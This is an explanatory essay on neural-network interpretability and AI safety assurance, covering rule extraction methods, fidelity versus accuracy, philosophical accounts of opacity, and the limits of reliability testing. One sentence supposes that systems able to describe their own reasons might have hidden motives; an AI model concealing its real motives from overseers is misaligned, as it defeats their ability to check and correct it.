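Sebastian Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* introduced validity interval analysis, which can prove that a rule holds for a network. He designed it for networks whose hidden units don't correspond to named concepts and can be partly active.

Suppose the inputs to our 2-of-3 unit can take any value from 0 to 1, and we want to prove that it fires whenever A and B are both at least 0.8. If it didn't fire, 2A + 2B + 2C would be at most 3. Since A is at least 0.8 and C is at least 0, 2B would be at most 1.4, so B would be at most 0.7. This contradicts the condition that B is at least 0.8, so the rule holds for all of the infinitely many inputs it covers. If we lower both limits to 0.7, the proof fails because the rule is no longer true. When A and B are 0.7 and C is 0, the total is −0.2, so the unit doesn't fire.

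Thrun's method checks whether a rule holds for a whole network. It gives each unit an interval of possible activations, assumes the rule is false, and works forwards and backwards through the layers to narrow the intervals. If no possible activations remain, the rule is true. To find rules worth proving, Thrun started from a single input and widened the range around it as long as the proof worked.

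He tested the method on a network that had learned from 8,192 examples how a five-jointed robot arm moves. The rules had to separate safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table it stood on. One proven rule classed a position as safe if the second joint was at no more than 90.5 degrees and the third at no more than 27.3 degrees, regardless of the other three. That rule covered 17.1 percent of all positions, but the first 100 rules together covered only 47.8 percent, and 10,000 rules covered 84.4 percent. The rules were narrowest where the arm came close to the table, where a safety engineer would most want simple ones.

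A proof also shows only that a rule is true of the network. If the network has learned the arm's geometry wrongly, the arm can satisfy the rule and still hit the table. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that anyone would find compact and accurate rules for every network.

A later result supports his caution. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) proved that checking whether a rule holds for a network of ReLU units is co-NP-complete, even for simple if-then rules. A ReLU unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. One counterexample refutes a rule, but no known method can always find one, or show that none exists, without a search that may grow exponentially with the size of the network. This is the worst case, and many rules may be easy to check.

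### Growing a tree from the network's answers

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, describes an algorithm called TREPAN. It gives the network inputs and uses the outputs, not the weights, to grow a decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions that ends in a category.

TREPAN first replaces the correct labels on the training examples with the network's own answers, including the wrong ones. It then repeatedly extends the tree at the point where this could most improve fidelity, which is the share of inputs on which a simpler stand-in model gives the same output as the network. The score for each point is:

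share of cases that reach it × (1 − fidelity there)

A branch that receives 40 percent of cases and matches the network on 90 percent of them scores 0.04. A branch that receives 10 percent of cases and matches it on half of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends that branch first. The new question may be about one feature or an M-of-N condition.

Ordinary tree-growing methods run short of examples as the branches divide. TREPAN can generate more inputs that fit a branch and use the network to label them, so Craven and Shavlik had it use at least 1,000 cases to choose each question. But it draws each feature's value separately, so it may generate patients with combinations of symptoms that never occur together. A branch stops growing when the network gives nearly all its cases the same label, and Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 questions.

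TREPAN was compared with C4.5, a standard method that learns a decision tree directly from the data. All the figures are for cases the networks hadn't seen in training.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
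| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference for promoters wasn't statistically significant. They were also smaller. For protein-coding DNA, they averaged 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5's. Because TREPAN needs only a model's outputs, it also works on other opaque models. *CORTEX* (2025) cites a 2007 comparison on support vector machines, another type of classifier, in which TREPAN consistently extracted rules better than C4.5 did.

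### What makes extracted rules good?

By the mid-1990s there were enough methods to need a common standard. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed one. Four of their criteria concern the rules, and Zhou gives the usual definitions:

- Accuracy is the share of test cases that the rules classify correctly.
- Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the rules agree with the network.
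- Consistency means that rules extracted after different training sessions classify the test cases in the same way.
- Comprehensibility is how easily people can understand the rules. Researchers usually measure it by counting the rules and the conditions in each.

Duch's overview, *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, describes two properties of rule-extraction methods. Expressive power is the range of rules a method can produce, and translucency is the extent to which it uses the network's individual units. Towell and Shavlik's method is "decompositional" because it turns each unit into a rule, while TREPAN is "pedagogical" because it uses only the network's inputs and outputs. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) still sorts methods into these two groups.

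Fidelity and accuracy conflict when a network gets a case wrong, because the rules can either copy the mistake, which improves fidelity, or correct it, which improves accuracy. Zhou argues that people who want a readable classifier should aim for accuracy and ignore fidelity, while people who want to understand the network should aim for fidelity and ignore accuracy. The second group should not count it as a success if the rules are more accurate than the network.

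A safety team could run the rules instead of the network, and the safety case would then be about the rules. That would be close to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's proposal to use readable models from the start. If the network makes the decisions, the team needs rules that match its behavior.

### Why 95 percent fidelity may not be enough

Suppose a network sorts 1,000 scans into "urgent" and "not urgent" and gets 40 wrong. The extracted rules agree with it on 950 scans, so their fidelity is 95 percent. But all 40 errors could be among the 50 disagreements. The rules would then classify those 40 scans correctly and be right about 990 scans in total, compared with the network's 960. A reviewer who relied on the rules to find out how the network might harm patients would miss all 40 errors.

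In Towell and Shavlik's experiments, the rules agreed with the network on 93 percent of the training examples for DNA boundaries and 99 percent for promoters. On the examples the network got wrong, they agreed with it only 31 percent of the time for DNA boundaries and 10 percent for promoters. The 10 percent is a rough figure because, given the 99 percent overall agreement, the promoter networks can't have made many mistakes on those examples.

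We can also calculate how often TREPAN's tree repeats the network's mistakes, because on a task with two categories, one of them must be right whenever they disagree. For promoters, the network was wrong on 9.4 percent of test cases, the tree was wrong on 12.4 percent, and they disagreed on 14.3 percent. The tree therefore made the same mistake as the network on about 3.8 percent of cases, or two in five of the network's errors. For telling Democrats from Republicans by their votes in Congress, the same calculation gives about five in six. The votes tree is thus a better guide to its network's failures than the promoters tree, by a much wider margin than we would expect from their fidelity scores of 95.9 and 85.7 percent.

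Rare categories can also make fidelity look better than it is. In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from small networks that distinguish two types of breast cancer, and the rules matched the networks on 92.0 percent of cases. But only 8.7 percent of the tumours were of the rarer type, so a single rule that assigned every tumour to the common type would be right about 91 percent of the time and would probably match an accurate network about as often.

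High fidelity may not reveal that a network has stopped working well, either. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict house prices in California, using only homes in the middle 80 percent by income. He then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. It reproduced about 65 percent of the variation in them, both for those homes and for the highest-income tenth, which the network had never seen. But the network's typical error was 0.52 for the first group and 0.93 for the second.

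Developers can partly address the problem by reporting fidelity separately for the network's known errors, each dangerous category, and new conditions, but they can't do this for errors they haven't found. Even rules with perfect fidelity on every test might not be faithful, meaning they might not name the factors that produced the behaviour. As Clark's "Newtonian" account allowed, a rule can fit what a network does even if the network doesn't use it.

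### Rules for deep networks

Most later methods stayed with small networks. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) extracts rules as a logic program. Its best rules were 94 percent accurate on a task where the network scored 96.3 percent and a tree learned directly from the data scored 84.4 percent, much the same pattern as TREPAN's. According to Geng and colleagues, methods that extract rules layer by layer don't scale because the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

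The NEUROLOGIC method starts from a single layer of a network. Its developers tested it on a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with 66 million parameters. The network labels tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. For each emotion, they picked the 15 units in a layer that best separated it from the others and gave each unit a threshold. Rules could then use "this unit is above its threshold" as a condition. A tree-learning program reduced the combinations of conditions to short rules. The 114 rules from the last layer, with about five conditions each, classified 80.58 percent of tweets correctly, compared with 80.59 percent for the network itself.

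This is impressive for a network so much larger than Thrun's or Towell and Shavlik's, but equal accuracy doesn't guarantee fidelity. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 19.4 percent of tweets could disagree on as many as 39 percent. The rules also start from the last layer, after most of the network's computation. Rules from the first layer were only 39 percent accurate, so a clear separation between the emotions must develop between those two layers, and the last-layer rules don't explain how.

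The conditions also refer to numbered units, which mean nothing to a reader. Geng and colleagues translated them by hiding words in a tweet to see which ones switched a rule off. For sadness, the words included "sad", "lost" and "depression". On a scale where 1 is perfect, the translated version scored 0.50 at identifying sad tweets, compared with 0.30 for a standard dictionary of emotional words, but it was still crude. Geng and colleagues say that finding a general way to translate such conditions remains a challenge. It would be harder for a retinal scan made up of 29 million brightness values, because people can list words that might make a tweet sad but would first have to work out what to hide in a scan.

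## What exactly is hidden from us in a deep neural network?

A deep neural network has many hidden layers. Its developers can read every weight and line of code and record every activation, but they still describe it as opaque. The philosopher William McNeill, in *Interpreting opacity* (2022), finds this puzzling, since we seem to know everything that goes on inside. To solve the puzzle, we have to say what people still don't know when they have all of a network's numbers, and which people we mean.

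### Opaque to whom?

The term "epistemic opacity" comes from work on computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines two versions of it:

- A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a particular time if the person doesn't know about some epistemically relevant part of it.
- A process is essentially epistemically opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all the relevant parts.

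"Epistemic" means "related to knowledge". What counts as relevant depends on the process. For example, one reader of a mathematical proof may need to check a step that another finds too trivial to mention.

Suppose a clinician doesn't know which scanner supplied the training scans for the retinal network. The network is opaque to her in the weaker sense, but she could find out by email. Nobody could follow the millions of multiplications the network performs, so if those are relevant, the network is essentially opaque to everyone.

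Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "opacity" sometimes refers to a property of an AI system and sometimes to the situation of the people dealing with it. Humphreys's definitions fit the second use. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) point out in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that some opacity affects only certain users, for example when a company keeps its model secret. The harder kind comes from the complexity of the computation and affects everyone.

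Opacity also depends on what people want to do with a model. Ratti (2026) gives an example from cancer genomics in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. A biologist who wants to explain how a tumour develops can't match the parts of a very large model to the parts of a biological mechanism. This matters much less to a biologist who only wants to sort tumours into types, because clinical and laboratory measurements can confirm the types.

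Humphreys later described a further problem, representational opacity, which concerns what a network's internal numbers stand for. According to Ratti, Humphreys gave two reasons why these numbers are hard to interpret. The representation is distributed, and the numbers are implicit, meaning that somebody has to work out what they refer to, often without a known method. In a weather simulation, a variable stands for air pressure because a programmer decided it would, but a network's internal features may not match any human concept.

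### The algorithm, the code and the run

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three things that people might know about a program:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general procedure that turns inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

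The single retinal network involves two algorithms. The developers know the training algorithm because they chose it. They know the algorithm that training produced, which turns a scan into "urgent", only as an enormous list of weights, so they lack functional transparency. They have more structural transparency, because a programmer can understand the code that multiplies activations by weights. Run transparency depends on the hospital's records. If the hospital keeps each scan and logs the scanner and software version, an investigator can repeat the calculation exactly without learning why the answer was "urgent".

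People can also understand an algorithm and still miss a problem in a particular run. No one could tell from the retinal system's weights that someone had connected another manufacturer's scanner, though that change made the system far less accurate. Creel's example is a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can corrupt the stored data even if the program is perfect. Mistakes in code can also go unnoticed. Cosmologists found errors in standard software only when they compared the results of two packages that were supposed to calculate the same thing.

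Creel disagrees with Humphreys's emphasis on speed as the reason long computations are opaque. Even a simple sum on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, and a programmer can examine the log afterwards. The number of steps is a more serious obstacle. Even a person who had checked every step might not know how the steps work together, so structural transparency doesn't guarantee functional transparency.

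People can have one kind of transparency without the others, so a tool that provides only one may still be useful. LIME, a method that Creel discusses, fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around a single input. A doctor might learn from it that sneezing, a headache and the absence of fatigue led to a diagnosis of flu. Creel counts this as a type of functional transparency, although the diagnostic system never uses the formula. That seems generous, because a formula, like extracted rules, can match a model's answers without describing how the model reached them.

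### Which property makes a network opaque?

Søgaard (2024) defines two kinds of opacity in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives a particular output for a particular input. It is training-opaque if they can't say how its weights resulted from its training data. A similar distinction applies to a doctor, who could justify a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by saying that the symptoms match those of past patients.

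Other writers had blamed opacity on five properties of deep networks. To test each one, Søgaard takes a model that people find easy to understand and adds the property. If the model becomes opaque, the property is sufficient for opacity.

| Property | What it means | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has a huge number of weights | Yes | No |
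| Continuity | Its values can vary smoothly | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Its output doesn't always change in proportion to its input | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Its hidden units have no meaning assigned in advance | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training adjusts the weights a few examples at a time | No | Yes, if the order of the examples affects the result |

His two simple models are a small decision tree and a Naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each feature occurs in each category and combines the resulting probabilities as if the features were independent. People can follow a small Naive Bayes classifier even though probabilities are continuous, so continuity alone can't make a model hard to understand. Instrumentality isn't sufficient either, because a unit that combines several inputs may be no harder to understand than mass, which combines volume and density.

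For nonlinearity, Søgaard gives an example with two steps:

1. If *x* is more than 30, let *y* = 3*x* + 4. Otherwise let *y* = *x*.
2. If *y* is more than 15, the output is 4*y* + 3. Otherwise the output is *x*.

With a little work, we can see that the output is *x* for values up to 15, 4*x* + 3 for values above 15 and up to 30, and 12*x* + 19 for anything higher. A long chain of such steps would be hard to follow, but Søgaard says the difficulty comes from its length, which is a matter of size.

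This answer doesn't fully account for how size and nonlinearity may interact. A long chain of nonlinear steps is harder to follow than an equally long sum, so nonlinearity may make the effect of size much worse even if it is harmless by itself. A test that adds one property at a time can't detect this. Søgaard replies that some deep networks lack some of the five properties, and that he has found no small model that is inference-opaque. He admits that he can't prove size is the only source of inference-opacity.

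It is also unclear what counts as small. Network A had 73 parameters, and philosophers argued for years about why it accepted "Dogs have fur". It may be a counterexample unless 73 parameters counts as large, in which case almost every useful model is large too.

### A huge simple model and a tiny network

Søgaard's claim about size is easiest to test on a Naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters. Each parameter comes from a simple count, so the model is training-transparent. If the model classifies film reviews, we can explain one result by saying that four positive words outweighed two negative ones, and another by saying that eight outweighed four. But Søgaard argues that as reviews get longer, there will eventually be too many words for anyone to keep in mind.

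If a sentiment classifier counts all words equally, "there were twice as many positive words as negative ones" explains its verdict however long the text is. The model is opaque only if its weights differ in ways that nobody can summarise. The length of the shortest description that is accurate enough therefore matters more than the number of parameters, which is a rough proxy for it.

Søgaard's remedy also relies on short descriptions. He proposes looking for the stand-in model with the lowest value of:

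total disagreement with the network + λ × number of parameters in the stand-in

The number λ (lambda) determines how much a longer description counts against a stand-in. Suppose a tree with 15 questions disagrees with a network on 60 test scans, and a tree with 200 questions disagrees on 10. If we count each question as one parameter and set λ to 0.1, the scores are 61.5 and 30, so the long tree wins. If λ is 0.5, the scores are 67.5 and 110, and the short tree wins. The right value depends on how much the audience can follow and how much error they can accept.

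The formula also explains why some popular methods fall short. Pruning can remove 19 out of 20 weights from a network with little loss of performance, but that would still leave 50,000 weights in a network that started with a million. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected an output, are short enough to read, but Søgaard cites research that found them unreliable.

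His other hard case is a network with only two weights. Let both weights start at 0, and train the network by the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.5. Example A has both inputs on and a correct output of 1. Example B has only the first input on and a correct output of 0. The final weights depend on which example comes first:

A then B: (0, 0) → (0.5, 0.5) → (0.25, 0.5)

B then A: (0, 0) → (0, 0) → (0.5, 0.5)

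Although anyone can see what the finished network does with its inputs, nobody could tell from the numbers 0.25 and 0.5 which examples produced them, or in what order. Søgaard therefore thinks that even this network is training-opaque.

However, we have just followed its training easily because we had a complete record. The single retinal network's training was far too long for anyone to follow by hand, even with perfect records. So training-opacity comes partly from missing records and partly from the length of the history, which is another kind of size. Søgaard suggests predicting the finished network from a few broad characteristics of its data, but accepts that this would leave out the individual steps.

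Training-opacity doesn't imply inference-opacity. Søgaard points out that a network's random starting weights could, by extraordinary coincidence, match those of a trained network. The two networks would be equally easy or hard to interpret, even though only one had been trained.

### Why training is hard to predict

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, use the term "learning opacity" for our lack of understanding of why training unfolds as it does, for example why it settles quickly, slowly or not at all. Developers can have the data, code and learning algorithm, which together describe the process perfectly, and still be unable to predict how it will go. Stein and Raidl attribute this to three properties that training shares with complex natural systems.

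One is sensitivity to starting conditions. Biologists model the size of a population with a formula that, for one growth rate, is:

next *x* = 4 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

After ten steps, *x* is about 0.53 if it starts at 0.51 and about 0.996 if it starts at 0.52. Networks are also sensitive to the range from which developers draw the random starting weights. In experiments by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio, using a different range changed the error rate on new examples by up to 12 percentage points. This is a looser kind of sensitivity than the formula's, because changing the range affects all the weights at once.

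Another is feedback. Each change to a weight depends on the current values of the others, and then affects how they change. In the two-weight network, example B had no effect when it came first, but when it came second, it lowered a weight that example A had just raised. With millions of weights, researchers struggle to find a useful formula for the whole process, so they have to experiment and generalise from the results.

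The last is sensitivity to context, and a network's context is its training data. Bengio and colleagues trained a network to recognise shapes, starting with regular ones such as squares and circles. Its later performance depended on when they switched to more varied shapes. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang altered a single training image too slightly for anyone to see, and the trained model changed its predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

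Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because removing these properties would change how networks learn. They may be right about predicting the details, but a process that is unpredictable in detail can still have a simple description at a coarser level. Nobody can predict which hare a lynx will catch, but biologists have equations for the rise and fall of the lynx and hare populations. Stein and Raidl also suggest looking for coarser descriptions of training.

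Learning opacity matters most for safety when developers retrain a network, as De Fauw and colleagues did to make theirs work with the new scanner. Nobody could have predicted everything else the retraining might change, so earlier test results are weaker evidence about the retrained system.

### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Scientists also use networks to study the world. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that the main obstacle to this is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to represent. She considers opacity less of an obstacle than people assume.

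She imagines a climate model that has to calculate factorials, such as 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. There are several ways to program this, and scientists who know the program gets factorials right don't need to know which one it uses. But a perfectly clear model may teach us little. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, people move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group, and the groups end up living apart. Everyone could see how the model worked, but for some time nobody knew whether real cities had become segregated in that way.

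Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that a deep network differs from a factorial program. We have a short rule that gives the factorial of any number, but no such rule for what a network computes. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits from black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible inputs, and people have labelled only tens of thousands of them.

Räz and Beisbart also argued that researchers can't fully explain why networks do well on new cases. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that networks could memorise randomly shuffled labels for their training images. The same networks could presumably have memorised the real labels, but when trained on those, they also did well on new images.

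Their best argument is that link uncertainty and opacity are hard to separate. One model for assessing pneumonia patients learned that those with asthma were less likely to die. They survived more often because hospitals had treated them more intensively, so sending them home would have been dangerous. To discover that the model was badly linked to the world, somebody had to find out what it relied on, which meant understanding the model.

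Opacity can also come from a network's training data. Astronomers are considering training networks on simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Doboszewski and Elder argue that these simulations are opaque too. A network trained on them could therefore pass on their problems even if people understood all its weights.

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, sets out what it would take for someone who predicts an event with a network to understand why the event happened:

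1. The network must contain an explanation, for example one that cites a law, a cause or a mechanism.
2. The explanation must be true, or at least fit the main observations.
3. The person must accept the explanation.
4. The person must be able to reason with it, for example about what would have happened in other circumstances.
5. The person must have good reasons to accept it.

He applies these conditions to networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading physics-based model. Programmers put the equations of fluid flow into the physics-based model, so we know its forecasts rest on laws of nature. A network may have learned something equivalent, but scientists who have only trained and tested it can't tell, and they can't accept, justify or reason with an explanation they haven't found.

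In one apparent exception, researchers trained a network on the orbits of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had designed the network to represent forces between pairs of bodies, and had built in Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". He concludes that successful predictions don't automatically provide an explanation, though he doesn't rule out finding explanations in other networks, and he agrees with Sullivan that networks can help scientists in other ways.

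### When the model is what we need to understand

A safety team has a different aim from the scientists in this debate. Moorfields needs to know how its network will behave, not to learn about retinal disease from it. Sullivan argues that we can understand the world without fully understanding the model, but a safety team wants to understand the model itself. Even if she is right, opacity may still be harmful in a safety case.

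Link uncertainty still matters, in a different form, because the safety claim about future patients rests on evidence from past ones. The new scanner broke the link between that evidence and the claim without changing any of the network's weights. A team that understood every weight would still need evidence about the patients and equipment the network will be used with.

Beisbart's conditions are useful if we apply them to the network's own behaviour. Suppose an analyst says that the network flagged a scan as urgent because of fluid beneath the retina. If this is right, and nothing else in the scan is a reason for urgency, digitally removing the fluid should change the recommendation. The team can test this prediction and then rerun the same scan with many other changes, which meteorologists can't do with a past day's weather.

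Søgaard imagines a doctor whose patients with sleep apnoea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. She might diagnose the next patient partly because of his eyebrows without realising it, and nobody could look inside her head to check. Søgaard concludes that networks are less opaque than people, since we could print out every step of a network's calculation. Access to the calculation makes it possible to test an explanation, though a printout alone doesn't provide one.

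What a safety team should do depends on what it doesn't know. It needs better logs if it doesn't know which scanner produced an image, and new tests if it doesn't know what retraining has changed. Neither will reveal the algorithm the network has learned. Somebody has to work that out from experiments or the network's internal parts, or the safety case has to be made without it.

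## Can a safety case rely on a network that nobody can explain?

Moorfields could treat its retinal network as a sealed box. It would stop asking how the network reaches its recommendations and simply point to the 997 test patients, on whom the network did at least as well as the best experts. Several philosophers think this kind of trust is reasonable. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We are right to rely on a process that has proved reliable, even if nobody can explain how it works.
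2. People can show that an opaque network is reliable without explaining it.
3. So a safety case doesn't need an explanation of the network.

Philosophers have mostly defended the first premise. The second is largely arithmetic, and whether it is true depends on how rare failures have to be.

### Trusting what nobody can explain

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, call their version of the argument computational reliabilism. It is based on process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this theory, people were justified in trusting their eyesight long before anyone knew how eyes work. Durán and Formanek apply the theory to computer simulations and discuss four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

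- Verification and validation: developers check that the program calculates correctly and that its results match the world.
- Robustness analysis: they check that the results survive reasonable changes to the model.
- Track record: they look at where similar methods have succeeded and failed.
- Expert knowledge: specialists use what they know to build the simulation and judge its results.

Moorfields could collect all four kinds of evidence without interpreting the network's weights. Durán and Karin Jongsma later extended the view to medical AI. Doboszewski and Elder quote them as saying that researchers may believe an AI system's results if the algorithm yields trustworthy ones "most of the time". Doboszewski and Elder agree that an opaque method can be reliable, even for making images of black holes, but they would trust it only where other methods provide independent checks on the results.

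Being right most of the time may be enough to justify believing a network's result, but it is a low standard for safety. We have good reason to believe the next recommendation of a network that reads 94.5 percent of scans correctly, yet an autopilot with the same success rate would soon kill people.

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, defends opaque systems in medicine. He discusses the demand, dating from the time of expert systems, that a system justify its advice by citing the causes at work and the principles for acting on them. London replies that medicine itself often can't meet this demand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods. He thinks it is more important to measure how accurately a system does a specific task.

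The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020), arguing that the idea of interpretability is unclear and that people want it mainly as a means to other ends, which they can often achieve in other ways. For example, a hospital that fears its network does worse for one ethnic group can compare error rates across groups.

These arguments make the first premise plausible, but aspirin and lithium had advantages that a new network lacks. Every pill of a drug contains the same chemical, and millions of people have taken these two over many decades. They are also unusual among the technologies we trust. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that scientific understanding usually contributes to a technology's reliability, as physics does for rockets. Modern AI has advanced mostly through experiments and benchmark scores.

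### Do we expect more of machines than of people?

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that if a machine takes over a job from a person, we should normally hold it to the same standard of explanation. A judge might explain a lenient sentence by saying that the offender seemed remorseful, and we don't ask to examine the judge's brain. Zerilli adds that human brains are at least as hard to follow as neural networks.

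Zerilli would often accept an explanation in terms of beliefs and aims. He borrows this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who noted that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to assume it knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli asks only that the explanation be short enough to understand and that it predict the system's outputs much better than chance. He doesn't claim that machines literally believe or want anything.

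One of his examples is a network that learned to tell wolves from huskies. Researchers used LIME to discover that it relied on snow in the background. The explanation "It believes that snow means a wolf" leaves out almost all of the network's calculations, but we can use it to predict when the network will go wrong and to see that its reason is a bad one.

Zerilli accepts explanations but objects to demanding deep ones in every case. He is mainly concerned with whether a particular decision was justified, and he says that preventing malfunctions may require a deeper understanding of the system. He also makes an exception for correlations that nobody can make sense of.

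Safety teams have another reason to treat machines differently from doctors. Different doctors make different mistakes, and a hospital usually has a second doctor who can notice them. If a hundred hospitals install the same network, they all get the same weaknesses. Zerilli also assumes the networks he discusses are too simple to have hidden motives. That may be true of a network that sorts photographs, but it isn't safe to assume it of every system that can write an account of its own reasons.

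### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, we set this probability to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. This follows from the rule of three, which works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

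The retinal system put none of its 252 urgent test patients in the "observation only" group, so the upper limit for the rate of that error is 3/252, or about 1.2 percent. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need to test 30,000 urgent patients without an error. About a quarter of the test patients were urgent, so it would have to follow up around 120,000 patients. That would be slow and expensive, but a large health service could do it.

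Aviation is much harder. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that nobody expects one in the whole working life of a type of aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, translate this into a rate of about one failure in a billion hours. The rule of three gives the amount of testing needed:

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 1,000 units |
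|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3 thousand | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A unit that met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 units on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

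In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) conclude that people who start with no opinion about a system and see it run for *t* hours without failing should give it a 50:50 chance of running for another *t* hours. Even odds of surviving a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

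Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because the common faults turn up first and later fixes tend to improve reliability less. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after 40 failures, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that long. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

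Testing can be practical for systems that act rarely and that developers can test quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input an hour and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 32 years. For one input a month, it is 16 days. Developers can't test the retinal network this quickly. It can process scans much faster than patients arrive, but somebody also has to know the right answer for each scan, and doctors take months to find out what was wrong with a patient.

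Testing can be very useful for less demanding targets. Ashmore argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warns that teams that only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### Why aircraft software passes

Regulators certify flight software without 340,000 years of testing because, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain, engineers also examine how it works. Suppose this examination makes them 95 percent confident that the software has no faults. If it then runs for *n* hours without failing, they can expect about another 10*n* hours without failure, whereas someone who knew nothing about the design could expect only about *n*.

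Engineers don't need confidence in the full billion hours on the first day. If the first few aircraft will fly for 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing is enough to begin with. A year without failures then supports the next, larger stage. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has criticised the method when it relies on tests and experience alone, but accepts it when engineers had good reason for confidence at the start.

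It is hard to see how anyone could have that initial confidence in an opaque network. The retinal network gets 5.5 percent of its recommendations wrong, so we know it has faults. Its developers can hope at best that none of these faults are dangerous, and they can't establish that by reading its weights.

Could the developers' track record fill the gap? Littlewood and Strigini suppose that a method has produced *n* successful systems and no failures. Someone with no earlier opinion of the method should give the next system this chance of success:

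(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

After ten successes, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next system won't meet its target. A track record is therefore useful evidence, as Durán and Formanek say, but it can't justify near certainty about a new network. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a team that wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand would have to be almost convinced before testing began.

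### When earlier tests stop counting

All these calculations assume that future conditions will resemble the tests. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes small networks that use a camera image to estimate an aircraft's position and heading on a runway. One network, trained only on afternoon images, had an error score of 3.3 on new afternoon images and 68.9 at night. The score combines the squared errors in position and heading. A network trained on all conditions had a lower night score of 15.7, but this was still about four times its afternoon score.

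A million successful afternoon landings would have given no evidence about how the system would perform at night. More generally, Littlewood and Strigini argue that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and they knew of no way to calculate its reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

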